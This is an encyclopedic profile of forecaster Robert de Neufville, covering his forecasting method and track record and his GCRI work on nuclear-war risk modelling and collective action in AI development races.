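# Robert de Neufville: political theorist, superforecaster and writer on catastrophic risk

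## From political theory to forecasting and catastrophic risk

Robert de Neufville trained as a political theorist and became a forecaster and a writer on catastrophic risk. He makes judgmental forecasts, which are probabilities that a person assigns to future events by reasoning, not by using a statistical model alone. He is also a superforecaster, a title that the Good Judgment Project research team and its successor company give to their most accurate forecasters. From 2013 to 2021 he worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank that studies the risk of events severe enough to threaten human civilization, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic. He now writes *Telling the Future*, a newsletter about forecasting and politics.

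### Education, teaching and journalism

De Neufville graduated from Harvard in 1992 with a degree in government, Harvard's name for political science. The fullest account of the years that followed is his own, in *Robert de Neufville, Writer and Superforecaster*, an interview for 92 Report, a podcast about his graduating class. He said his classmates shaped him more than his courses did, but he singled out Stanley Hoffmann's course on ethics and international relations (he was unsure of the exact title). Hoffmann, a scholar of international politics, taught through what de Neufville called a humanist lens, paying attention to the morality of what states do. He assigned films and literature as well as academic articles. De Neufville said this mixture influenced his own teaching, and that he still mixes academic theory with art and jokes in his writing.

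After graduating, he moved to New York, where he helped design a preparation course for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. He then spent a couple of years as a management consultant in Booz Allen & Hamilton's media and entertainment practice. He liked the money and feeling important, but could not get excited about "fractionally improving Viacom's net margin". He wanted work that mattered to him intellectually, so he applied to graduate schools in political science and went to the University of California, Berkeley, to study political theory.

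Most of political science tries to explain how politics works, including why voters choose as they do and why states go to war. Political theory asks how people ought to live together, what makes a government legitimate and what citizens owe one another, often by reading earlier thinkers closely. De Neufville described the subject, as political science departments teach it, as a hybrid of philosophy and intellectual history. He was interested in how people live together in communities and in the moral questions this raises. When he calls himself a political theorist "by vocation", he is alluding to a well-known article in the field, which he did not name. He means that he thinks the way political theorists do, and he told 92 Report that having the vocation was not the same as wanting to be a professor or being a good candidate for the job.

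He took a master's degree in 1996, according to GCRI, and spent more than a decade in graduate school. He left without a doctorate around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. He had found much of the academic environment toxic and did not want to spend his career writing journal papers. He had also lost interest in his dissertation because he had worked out the problem to his own satisfaction. His adviser urged him to finish. De Neufville has said that he would have loved to have the credential, though he does not regard the training as wasted.

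Teaching was the part of academic life he enjoyed, apart from the grading. He taught international relations, comparative politics and political theory at Berkeley and San Francisco State, according to the introduction to *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020), a podcast interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He came to think he never really understood a topic until he had tried to explain it to an intelligent non-expert, and he has since said much the same about writing.

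One Berkeley program paid fairly well and San Francisco State paid something close to a living wage, but community colleges offered him about $1,000 to teach a class for a semester. When he looked for other work during a recession, he found that ten years in academia had made him less employable than he had been in 1992. He took freelance editing jobs and eventually moved to Hawaii, reasoning that he could do such work just as well there as in the San Francisco Bay Area.

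He was also writing about politics for the public. According to an early GCRI biography, he blogged at *Anthropocene*, his own site on the future of the human race, at Big Think, and at *Democracy in America* on *The Economist*'s website. He wrote about three pieces a week for Big Think, a pace that now puzzles him because he is usually a slow and fussy writer. His work also appeared in *The Washington Monthly*, *The New Republic*, *The National Interest* and *California* magazine. Some of it was book reviews, which paid around $300 each, including the time spent reading the book.

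Podcast hosts have introduced de Neufville as someone who has written for *The Economist*, which listeners would naturally take to mean the magazine. He corrected this on 92 Report, saying that he contributed only to the online blog, for a little while, and found it difficult. He added that the well-known names on his résumé do not necessarily mark his best work.

### The forecasting tournament

De Neufville got into forecasting through a distraction from his dissertation. In *How to Predict the Future with Accuracy*, an interview on the Canadian think tank podcast Policy Prompt, he recalled spending a lot of time in graduate school on Pro Trade, an early fantasy sports site where players predicted athletes' statistics. At first he won essentially every competition. He credits method more than insight, since he projected each athlete's numbers from past performance while most of his rivals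 seemed to go on a good feeling about the week. The site was small and his rivals unsystematic, so the wins are weak evidence of unusual talent, but they convinced him that he would be good at forecasting other things.

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament to find out whether anyone could forecast geopolitical events with useful accuracy. There was good reason to doubt it, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had already shown, in a study that became the book *Expert Political Judgment*, that experts were poor at estimating the chances of political events. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who applied a single system or ideology to every question, did worst, and that "foxes", who looked at a problem from many angles, did somewhat better.

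Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of several research teams in IARPA's tournament. The project recruited members of the public and asked them for probabilities on questions about world politics. It measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, averaged over forecasts, so a lower score is better. De Neufville regards this scorekeeping as the main difference between the tournament and ordinary punditry. Television commentators have an incentive to say something striking, and nobody goes back to check whether they were right.

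Tetlock's team looked for people who consistently forecast well, put them together in teams and combined their forecasts with an algorithm. The top performers became the superforecasters. Consistency matters because one forecast is almost no evidence of skill. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance may just be lucky when it happens, but a hundred such forecasts can be compared with how often the events occurred.

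De Neufville told the Future of Life Institute that the superforecasters beat subject-matter experts, which he called a low bar, and also intelligence analysts with access to classified information, while "basically just using Google". He said that as a group they were more accurate 300 days before a question resolved than others were at 100 days. These comparisons come from a participant who later forecast for the company that markets the method. They also describe the group as a whole, so they are little evidence of how well any one member forecast.

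He heard about the project in a National Public Radio interview with Elaine Rich, one of its forecasters, and signed up immediately. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said this was in about the tournament's third year. He qualified as a superforecaster in his first year, which the hosts of Policy Prompt date to 2014.

Biographies of de Neufville usually put him among the top 2% of participants. In April 2022, Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, said the superforecaster title went to people who consistently finish in the top 2% of their pool. De Neufville said he believed that was right but did not know exactly how the standard worked. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, owns "superforecaster" as a trademark and still awards the title through its public forecasting site. The title is good evidence that its holder scored well in a large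 pool under one organization's rules, but de Neufville has pointed out that many good forecasters on other platforms have never received it.

He likes the word "superforecasting" even less. He told the Future of Life Institute that forecasters who use it are a little like a professional basketball player who claims to play "super basketball". He also thinks the press exaggerated the story of ordinary people beating the professionals. The superforecasters were not known as pundits, but as a group they were highly educated, often with advanced degrees, and comfortable enough with numbers to build a simple spreadsheet model. Intelligence test scores were among the strongest predictors of accuracy, although many very intelligent people forecast badly. Quite a few superforecasters were political scientists, so his background was less unusual in the group than press accounts suggest.

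### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

De Neufville was already writing for GCRI when he earned the title. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the institute in 2011, after a conversation at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, according to GCRI's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. Baum is its executive director. GCRI describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that connects scholarship with practical decisions in government and industry. Its staff have worked remotely from the start. GCRI's *NonProphets Podcast* notice announces an interview with Baum about forecasting and preventing global catastrophes, on the podcast that de Neufville co-hosts with other superforecasters.

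GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates his involvement to 2013. How he came to the institute is unclear. GCRI's notices about him cover his degrees, blogs and duties, but not how he and Baum met or who approached whom. The biography GCRI published when it welcomed him as a "Professional Associate" describes him as a blogger with political science degrees and does not mention forecasting, so the superforecaster title probably played no part in his arrival.

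His first job there was a digest of the news. GCRI announced a trial run, in partnership with de Neufville, of regular summaries of anything new that bore on global catastrophic risk, and the trial became a monthly series. The range was wide. Entries collected with GCRI's *GCR News Summary January 2014* (2014) include these:

- the first daily average above 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii (May 2013);
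- an artificial intelligence program, ConceptNet, that matched an average four-year-old on parts of a standard intelligence test (July 2013);
- a US government shutdown that left the Centers for Disease Control without enough staff to monitor safety at high-security biological laboratories (October 2013);
- a temporary agreement to limit Iran's uranium enrichment (November 2013).

The series was still running in 2015. According to entries archived with GCRI's *GCR News Summary April 2015* (2015), he and Baum had also contributed material to a Global Challenges Foundation report on 12 areas of risk to civilization.

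In August 2016 GCRI promoted him to Director of Communications. Baum announced in GCRI's newsletter that de Neufville would run the website and newsletter and lead a renewed program of media outreach. A donation from Pattern, an AI company, paid for his work. The promotion also put him on the leadership team alongside Baum, Barrett and Grant Wilson, the deputy director. GCRI later cut the team to three people, including de Neufville but not Wilson.

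Much of the communications work was routine. The newsletter covered new papers, staff and the institute's advising program, through which anyone interested in global catastrophic risk could ask for career advice or offer to collaborate. De Neufville answered questions about the program on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and described the program as a way to build a community around the subject.

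Some of it called for political judgment. GCRI credited de Neufville with helping it to "chart our course through the complex terrain of US and global politics", and cited its statements on racism and on the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol as examples. The Capitol statement was awkward for an institute that promises to be nonpartisan. In a newsletter that month, archived with GCRI's *November Newsletter* (2021), the institute justified the statement in terms of catastrophic risk, linking the attack to visions of genocide against non-white people and to disinformation that weakens the response to climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. After many private conversations with others in the field, GCRI concluded that nonpartisanship remained important but did not require silence on subjects that divide the parties.

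The same year, GCRI also looked into the effects of talking to governments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Doing so might persuade governments to guard against AGI's dangers, or it might prompt some of them to build it carelessly. GCRI interviewed people with relevant knowledge but did not resolve the question and published nothing on it that year. It did not say what part de Neufville played.

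Besides his communications work, de Neufville co-wrote GCRI papers on nuclear war and on AI. GCRI announced in its 2021 annual report that he would step down that December "to pursue other activities", and promoted its project manager, McKenna Fitzgerald, to deputy director. On April 27, 2022, he told 80,000 Hours that he was wearing mostly "one single hat": a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund was paying him to write *Telling the Future*, and he was still forecasting for Good Judgment Inc.

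## How he makes a forecast and how his forecasts have fared

De Neufville starts a forecast with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar past situations. To forecast whether a candidate will win an election, he looks for similar elections and counts how often candidates in that position won. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of an event that had happened seven times in the last 50 years, which suggests a 14% chance for the coming year.

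Seven events in 50 years are too few for a precise estimate, and would be unsurprising if the true annual chance were anywhere from about 7% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that the chance has stayed the same, which de Neufville doubts for pandemics. He would count the 1918 influenza, but he thinks the background risk may have been very different by 2020.

Deciding which past cases are similar enough to count is harder than the arithmetic, and he thinks it is the hardest part to teach. A president seeking re-election in a weak economy could be compared with all incumbents, with incumbents of the same party, or with those who ran in weak economies, and the re-election rates will differ. He told Policy Prompt that when he is unsure which comparison is best, he tries several and triangulates.

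He then adjusts for what is different this time. One set of questions was about death rates among certain age groups in English districts, a subject he knew nothing about. He thought about the coming flu season, diabetes, poverty and Brexit, but mostly he extended existing trends. He keeps his models simple because complicated ones tend to fit noise in past data and give falsely precise answers.

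He gives his forecast as a whole-number percentage. He told 92 Report that he can't be as precise as 67.3%, though he thinks superforecasters can often tell 50% from 52%. Turning percentages into frequencies helps him, so he thinks of 2% as one time in 50. When a forecast is near 0% or 100%, he worries about causes that nobody has thought of, because a forecast of 98% leaves only 2% for all of them.

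He settles on his own forecast before looking at anyone else's, so that theirs won't influence it. Then he reads what the others have written. Good Judgment's forecasters work partly in teams, and he values colleagues who do their own research and criticize his reasoning. He has cited evidence that teams of good forecasters do slightly better than individuals. That evidence is open to dispute. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) re-examined the statistical case for teams and training.

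Good Judgment Inc. combines the individual forecasts into one. De Neufville said it roughly takes the median and then moves it away from 50%, which is called extremizing. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. One simple way to extremize is to square the odds, so that 70%, or 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. The company may also give more weight to recent forecasts, but some of the procedure is proprietary and de Neufville does not know the details.

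### Keeping score

The Brier score for a set of N yes-or-no forecasts is

(1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the probability given to the event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and Σ means adding up over all the forecasts. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. The IARPA tournament used an older version that adds the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its not happening. This doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

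Calibration is a narrower test of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Someone could be well calibrated by giving the base rate every time, without telling likely cases from unlikely ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster tells those cases apart.

A forecaster's score depends on how hard the questions were. De Neufville notes, for example, that he can forecast the sunrise very accurately. He thinks the best test is to compare forecasts with those of other people and prediction markets. He told the Future of Life Institute that his score over the previous year beat many other people's, but did not give the number.

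The Good Judgment Project kept the records of de Neufville's forecasts during the tournament. He now logs his forecasts on the website Fatebook and links to the log from his newsletter. After a miss, he asks what probability he should have given with the information available at the time. Nobody else scores the newsletter's forecasts, as he acknowledged on Policy Prompt. In interviews he mostly talks about his failures, and he told 80,000 Hours that the forecasts he is ashamed of stick in his mind. These examples are useful for understanding his mistakes but are a poor guide to how often he makes them.

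### The 97% forecast

The night before the 2016 US presidential election, de Neufville thought Hillary Clinton had a 97% chance of winning. Donald Trump won, and de Neufville says the question gave him his worst Brier score ever. That day's forecast scores 0.97², or 0.94, on the scale from 0 to 1, and 1.88 on the tournament's scale. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and 0.5.

In partial defence, he told the Future of Life Institute that he had made more than 30 forecasts at 97% and only this one had been wrong, so perhaps he was well calibrated and this was the 3% case. The arithmetic partly supports him. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 33 such forecasts should expect about one miss, and has a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97³³).

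But 33 forecasts are too few to reveal moderate overconfidence. If the events he rated at 97% happened only 95% of the time, he would have about an even chance of missing no more than once. If they happened 90% of the time, the chance of that would be about one in seven. He also gave the total from memory.

He soon stopped relying on this defence. He called the forecast terrible, and said he should have seen what Nate Silver saw. Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a little under 30%, because Silver allowed for the polls in several states being wrong in the same direction. Clinton could then lose several close states at once, whereas if the errors were independent, she could make up for losing one by winning another. De Neufville takes some comfort in how small the differences were that decided the election, but they are a good reason to have been unsure who would win, and therefore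 not to have said 97%.

### Brexit and COVID-19

Earlier that year he had given a 30% chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union. It did, and a 30% forecast scores 0.49 on the scale from 0 to 1. He said his forecast was more accurate than some other people's, although he too had thought Leave would lose.

During the pandemic he had many more questions to forecast. By April 2020 he was comparing his forecasts with those of infectious disease experts surveyed by FiveThirtyEight, and he thought the experts were doing terribly. On one question, he recalled, they gave perhaps a 5% or 10% chance to a total that was possible only if new positive tests in the United States fell from about 25,000 a day to 2,000 or 3,000 within a week. He put the chance at essentially zero. Earlier, the experts had underestimated cases and deaths even a week or two ahead, while good forecasters simply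 fitted an exponential curve and extended it. He admitted that the comparison was a little unfair, since some of the experts had probably spent only ten minutes on the survey.

He was less successful on vaccines. He had heard that a vaccine might be possible by November 2020, but found it "really hard to imagine a vaccine in the near future", because trials take time and earlier work on coronavirus vaccines had gone badly. He thought there might never be a very good one. Pfizer and BioNTech announced strong trial results that November, and Britain and the United States authorized their vaccine in December. He was closer on social distancing, which he thought had a good chance of lasting well into 2021. He gave no percentages, so nobody can score these remarks.

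When 80,000 Hours asked de Neufville for a forecast he was proud of, he said that early in 2020 he had realized before most people around him that lockdowns were coming, and had changed his own plans. He was not especially proud of it, because he thought it should have been obvious. Later, new Covid variants kept surprising him. He had looked up how often variants arise in other diseases, as his method requires, but was still repeatedly overconfident.

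### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In January 2022 a co-host of his podcast asked de Neufville whether Russia would invade Ukraine. He said probably not, because an invasion did not make sense. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), a question open to outside forecasters since December 10, had already cited a US intelligence report of Russian plans to attack with 175,000 troops.

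He changed his mind in February. Russia was moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts, which would have been unusually thorough for a bluff. He also began to take Vladimir Putin's statements of ideology more seriously. On February 13, de Neufville published a post subtitled "If we act like we're going to war, we're probably going to war" in *International Politics*, the foreign affairs section of his newsletter. Russia invaded on February 24.

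De Neufville's February post favored the correct outcome at about the time forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus were coming round to it, but well after Clay Graubard, a forecaster and graduate student in international relations. Hanania, a political commentator who compared his own forecasts with the Metaculus median, recorded that median at 49% on February 2, 60% on February 16 and 83% on February 21. Graubard told 80,000 Hours that he put the probability at 62% around January 1 and 88% at the start of February.

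He attributed his mistake to "mirror imaging", a term from intelligence work for assuming that other people see a situation as you do. He correctly expected that an attack on Kyiv would provoke a massive European response, but he assumed Putin would see this too and hold back. Graubard thought an invasion could look sensible to Putin, who might expect the West to do much less. De Neufville still defends the assumption that leaders try to act sensibly, because forecasting would be nearly impossible without it. He also wished he had consulted databases of past wars for a base rate, normally his first step.

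He misjudged the fighting as well. He thought Russia's army was somewhat overrated and that Ukraine would last longer than some people expected, but he did not think Kyiv would hold out indefinitely. He had mostly accepted the experts' view on this. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, an assessment from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the experts' judgments of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality".

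After Russia invaded Ukraine, de Neufville put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in the war at 4%. He had no good base rate, so he started with his earlier estimate of the risk of nuclear escalation in normal times, about 0.4% a year, and scaled it up. A forecaster he respected said 20%, which seemed much too high to him, while 1% seemed too low. He said one in 25 "felt right". By late April he thought 4% had been too high, and his estimate was closer to 1%. Russia used no nuclear weapon in those months, which is consistent with all of these estimates.

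### The 2024 election

De Neufville told Policy Prompt that he had given Kamala Harris more than a 50% chance of beating Trump in 2024, and that this was probably a mistake. On 92 Report, he described Harris as "somewhat more likely" to win. He then used 70% as a hypothetical figure to explain why one result cannot prove a forecast wrong ("if I say there's a 70% Harris wins and then she doesn't win").

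The difference matters for judging him, because a forecast of 55% for Harris would score 0.30 and one of 70% would score 0.49. He said that prediction markets had done better than he did, probably for the right reasons. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

The markets gave Trump lower odds than that might suggest. Two days before the vote, Fortune (2024) reported that Kalshi had Trump at 51%, down from almost 65% earlier that week, while PredictIt had Harris slightly ahead. Academic models were split too, with three predicting that Harris would win the Electoral College and five predicting Trump, according to the *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*. If de Neufville put Harris's chances only a little above 50%, his error was small and common among forecasters.

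He thinks the cause was bias. He finds it hard to imagine why anyone would vote for Trump, so he found it hard to believe that many people would. Trump's gains across so many groups of voters surprised him. He had misread Putin in much the same way, by failing to see the choice as Putin saw it. In the essay *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, names too much trust in preconceptions as one of the two main ways forecasters go wrong. De Neufville says he did a really good job forecasting the previous midterm elections, but he gave no numbers.

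### Superforecasters against analysts and experts

De Neufville often repeats that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had classified information. The claim became famous in 2013, when David Ignatius reported in *The Washington Post* that superforecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepted communications and other secret data. The analysts' forecasts came from the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market. Seth Goldstein and colleagues later compared forecasts on questions that both groups had answered, and found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was more accurate than the analysts' market.

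Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin re-examined this evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and argued that it compared forecasts combined in different ways. The analysts traded in a market, while the project's best results came from an algorithm that weighted and extremized a pool of forecasts. When the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts had. Some of the 30% advantage therefore came from the way the project combined its forecasts.

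De Neufville's experience helps explain why a market might do worse. The project ran one with play money, and he remembers contracts priced at 95% when he thought the true chance was 99.9%. He left them alone because he could earn more on other questions, and the prices stayed wrong.

A tie would still be impressive for people using Google. De Neufville suggests that secret information can even make forecasts worse, because people who have it give it too much weight. But he says the superforecasters' advantage has been proven only for political, social and economic questions, up to about two years ahead.

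The evidence that top forecasters outperform subject-matter experts is weaker still. Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compared the two directly, and thought the evidence too limited to support a general claim. Graubard credited his early forecast about the war in Ukraine partly to international relations theory and to long hours spent on this one conflict, which counts against the idea that generalists always win. De Neufville is often uninterested in experts' probabilities, but he relies on experts for facts and wants them to read his reasoning and tell him what he has missed.

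### What a policymaker can do with a probability

De Neufville recalls that when researchers found that some people could forecast well, there was excitement about what governments would do with the results. He thinks governments have done little. On Policy Prompt, he gave the example of a forecast that some country has an 8% chance of a coup. An official may not know whether 8% is a lot, let alone what to do about it. In December 2023, de Neufville published an interview with Michael Story about making forecasts useful. It ran in *Forecasting*, the newsletter's section on the subject, under the line "It's like we're firing these forecasts out into the void".

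*Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes the usual argument for numbers, which is that a precise number lets a decision maker decide whether to go ahead with a plan, whereas words like "probably" mean different things to different people and leave no track record to check. De Neufville would accept the point about track records, since his own reputation rests on one. But a decision maker needs more than a probability. If a precaution would completely prevent the damage from a coup, an 8% risk of one justifies spending up to 8% of the loss it would cause. To use that rule, they also have to know how large the loss would be and whether the precaution would work.

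He favours calculations of this kind, but thinks they will always be rough, because nobody can forecast everything that affects the value of an outcome. Better numbers would not fix leaders' incentives either. A leader who prevents a pandemic gets no credit, since nothing happens and the money looks wasted.

One of his remedies is for forecasters to explain their reasoning. Clients often care more about how he reached a figure such as 78% than about the figure itself. He thinks they are right to, because an explanation of what might cause an event can suggest what to do about it. He also recommends asking many related questions about a subject and working out with policymakers which ones matter. He is warier of detailed scenarios, because people tend to focus on the one described and overestimate its chances.

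His other main remedy is the conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if something else happens first. A government considering a mask mandate during a pandemic could ask how many people will die with a mandate and how many without one. Comparing the two forecasts can mislead, because governments tend to impose mandates when a pandemic is already bad. A good forecaster would therefore expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if masks save lives. De Neufville's solution is to ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate today, given what everyone knows now. The answer is much closer to what the government needs to know, but the forecast is hard to score because nobody can see how many people would have died under the other policy.

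## Research on nuclear war and AI governance at GCRI

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. At GCRI, de Neufville studied dangers that might be decades away, some of which have never happened. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expected the same techniques to help with forecasts ten years out, but that nobody had tested this. It is hard even to know which questions to ask about a year that far off. Forecasters also gain a lot of accuracy by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are, but this helps little with an AI catastrophe, which has no base rate.

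Good Judgment's platform accepted only whole percentages, so de Neufville rounded any probability below half a percent to zero. That would have included his estimate of the risk of nuclear escalation in normal times, about 0.4% a year. If that risk stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such event would be 33% (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰).

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

De Neufville recommends estimating the chance of an unprecedented event by estimating the chance of each step that would lead to it, a method called decomposition. Russia and the United States have never fought a nuclear war, but false alarms and international crises have happened often enough for forecasters to count them.

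Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's warning system has a 20% chance of producing a serious false alarm in the next ten years. If it does, there is a 10% chance that officers report it to the president as a real attack, and if they do, a 5% chance that the president launches missiles. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A president is far more likely to launch just after officers report incoming missiles than on an ordinary day, so an analyst who forgets to account for the earlier steps will get an answer that is much too low.

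Errors in the steps also multiply. If all three figures are twice as high as they should be, the answer is eight times too high, and with ten steps it would be about 1,000 times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but someone who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about the rest. The calculation covers only one route to war, so estimating the total risk requires a list of all the others.

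### A model of nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to draw up that list in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. GCRI released it in a working paper series that does not require peer review. The paper defines nuclear war as a nuclear attack by one state on another, so a terrorist bomb counts only if it sets off a war between states.

The obvious base rate is one nuclear war in the 72 years since 1945, or about 1.4% a year. The authors give four reasons to distrust it:

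- In 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and did not have to fear retaliation, so the Second World War may be a poor guide to later wars.
- The risk rises and falls with international politics.
- Several near misses could have ended differently.
- A large enough war would have left few people to do the counting, so survivors will always see a reassuring record.

The last two reasons suggest that the true rate is higher, but the first may mean it is lower, so there is no simple correction.

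They built instead on work by Martin Hellman, who in 2008 estimated how often a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale war between Russia and the United States. He used history to estimate that events that could start such a crisis happen at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that each has a 33% chance of starting one. He had no data for the last two steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and the escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives a rate between one in 5,000 and one in 200 a year.

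The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, even though Hellman treated the first two numbers as known. Baum and colleagues suggest that he should have used ranges for those two numbers as well, because they are based on only three events. Their product is a rate of one crisis in about 50 years, which is based on a single crisis.

The GCRI model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened and strikes first. In the other, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and "retaliates". The total yearly rate of nuclear war is

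λ = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F)

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, P_T is the chance that one of them does, λ_F is the rate of false beliefs about an attack, and P_F is the chance that one of those leads to a launch. Analysts multiply along each route and add the routes together.

The authors divided the two branches into 14 scenarios and sorted 60 historical incidents among them, including the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

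| Branch | Scenario | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First strike after intended escalation | Direct conventional war | 11 |
| | Proxy war | 9 |
| | Crisis without war | 9 |
| First strike after unintended escalation | Direct conventional war | 2 |
| | Proxy war | 0 |
| | Crisis without war | 3 |
| Mistaken retaliation after a nuclear explosion | Unauthorized use of a state's weapon | 4 |
| | Weapon built by a terrorist or other nonstate group | 4 |
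| | Accident on home soil | 3 |
| | Accident on foreign soil | 0 |
| Mistaken retaliation after a false alarm | Military exercise | 3 |
| | Nonmilitary event | 7 |
| | Human error | 3 |
| | Technical fault | 2 |

The incidents are most useful for showing what stopped them from escalating. In 1960 a new American radar system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile launch, with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers dismissed the warning partly because they knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The same alarm might have been harder to dismiss during a crisis. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* later drew on the GCRI paper for this incident.

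The counts are much less useful. The authors searched some categories more thoroughly than others, and expected to have found a larger share of the American incidents because the United States is relatively open about them. The entries also vary enormously in seriousness but count equally, so the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a material that does not exist, has the same weight as the Cuban missile crisis.

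The list also contains mistakes. It dates a memo from Henry Kissinger to President Johnson about bombing North Vietnam to 1968, but the memo is from October 1969, when Richard Nixon was president. It classifies a bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, as an accident on home soil, although Greenland belongs to Denmark. The foreign-soil category is empty, omitting the 1966 crash that dropped four American hydrogen bombs at Palomares, Spain. The list needs checking before anyone uses it to calculate rates.

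The paper does not calculate a total because that would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed a launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo deliberately. The two accounts imply very different probabilities of a launch.

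Four years later, de Neufville was willing to estimate the probability of nuclear use in Ukraine. The difference between forecasting and academic research, as he explained it to the Future of Life Institute, helps explain why. On a forecasting platform, his track record gives people a reason to take his 10% seriously. An academic paper has to persuade readers by its argument, and a superforecaster's estimate is just one piece of data.

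Even without numbers, Baum and colleagues question how far nuclear deterrence can be relied on, because 11 of their 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake and deterrence works best on leaders who choose deliberately. But this is weak evidence about the risk, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely they divided them, and they could have split deliberate escalation into ten types.

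They make a stronger point about international tension, which makes both threats and some kinds of false alarm more frequent and makes leaders more likely to act on them. If tension doubled all four terms in the equation, the risk of war would quadruple. They also stress the norm against using nuclear weapons, which raises the threshold for a leader to use them. They do not say who wrote which part, but de Neufville studied and taught both norms and relations between states.

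### Collective action and AI races

De Neufville's training is easier to see in *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), an article in the journal *Technology in Society*. Social scientists use the term "collective action" for situations in which the result depends on what many people do. De Neufville and Baum thought the growing literature on AI had paid too little attention to what social scientists already knew about such situations, so they introduced the theory and reviewed the work on AI.

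The article on collective action and AI that de Neufville co-wrote mainly distinguishes between situations where people's interests converge and those where they diverge. Developers choosing a common technical platform all gain from agreeing, even if they would prefer different platforms. In a collective action problem, each party acting in its own interest leads to a result that is worse for all of them. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a GCRI post introducing the article, de Neufville gave the prisoner's dilemma as an example.

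An invented race between two AI developers, A and B, shows how this works. Winning is worth 100. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 50 and leaves no winner; otherwise the one that rushed wins nine times in ten. If both rush, the chance of disaster is 40%, and otherwise each has an even chance. Their average payoffs are:

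| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A −2, B 62 |
| A rushes | A 62, B −2 | A 10, B 10 |

If A rushes while B is careful, for instance, A can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 62. Whatever B does, A gains 12 by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 10, though each would get 50 if both were careful.

The result depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each developer lost 200 in a disaster, rushing against a careful rival would be worth 32, less than the 50 from being careful. Being careful would also be better against a rival who rushed (−32 rather than −50). With these odds, being careful becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 110.

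Later work on AI races divides along these lines. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start from the prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Much depends on what governments believe about the danger, and they may fear losing the race more than an accident. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, people often answer calls to slow down by pointing to the strategic advantage the winner would gain.

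De Neufville and Baum recognized that AI races could bring useful AI sooner as well as cause harm. They reviewed work on near-term races, especially for military uses, and on long-term races to build AGI or superintelligence, and noted that near-term races could affect long-term ones. Harding, Turobov and Coyle (2026) contributed to a collection of essays on the limits of describing AI as an arms race.

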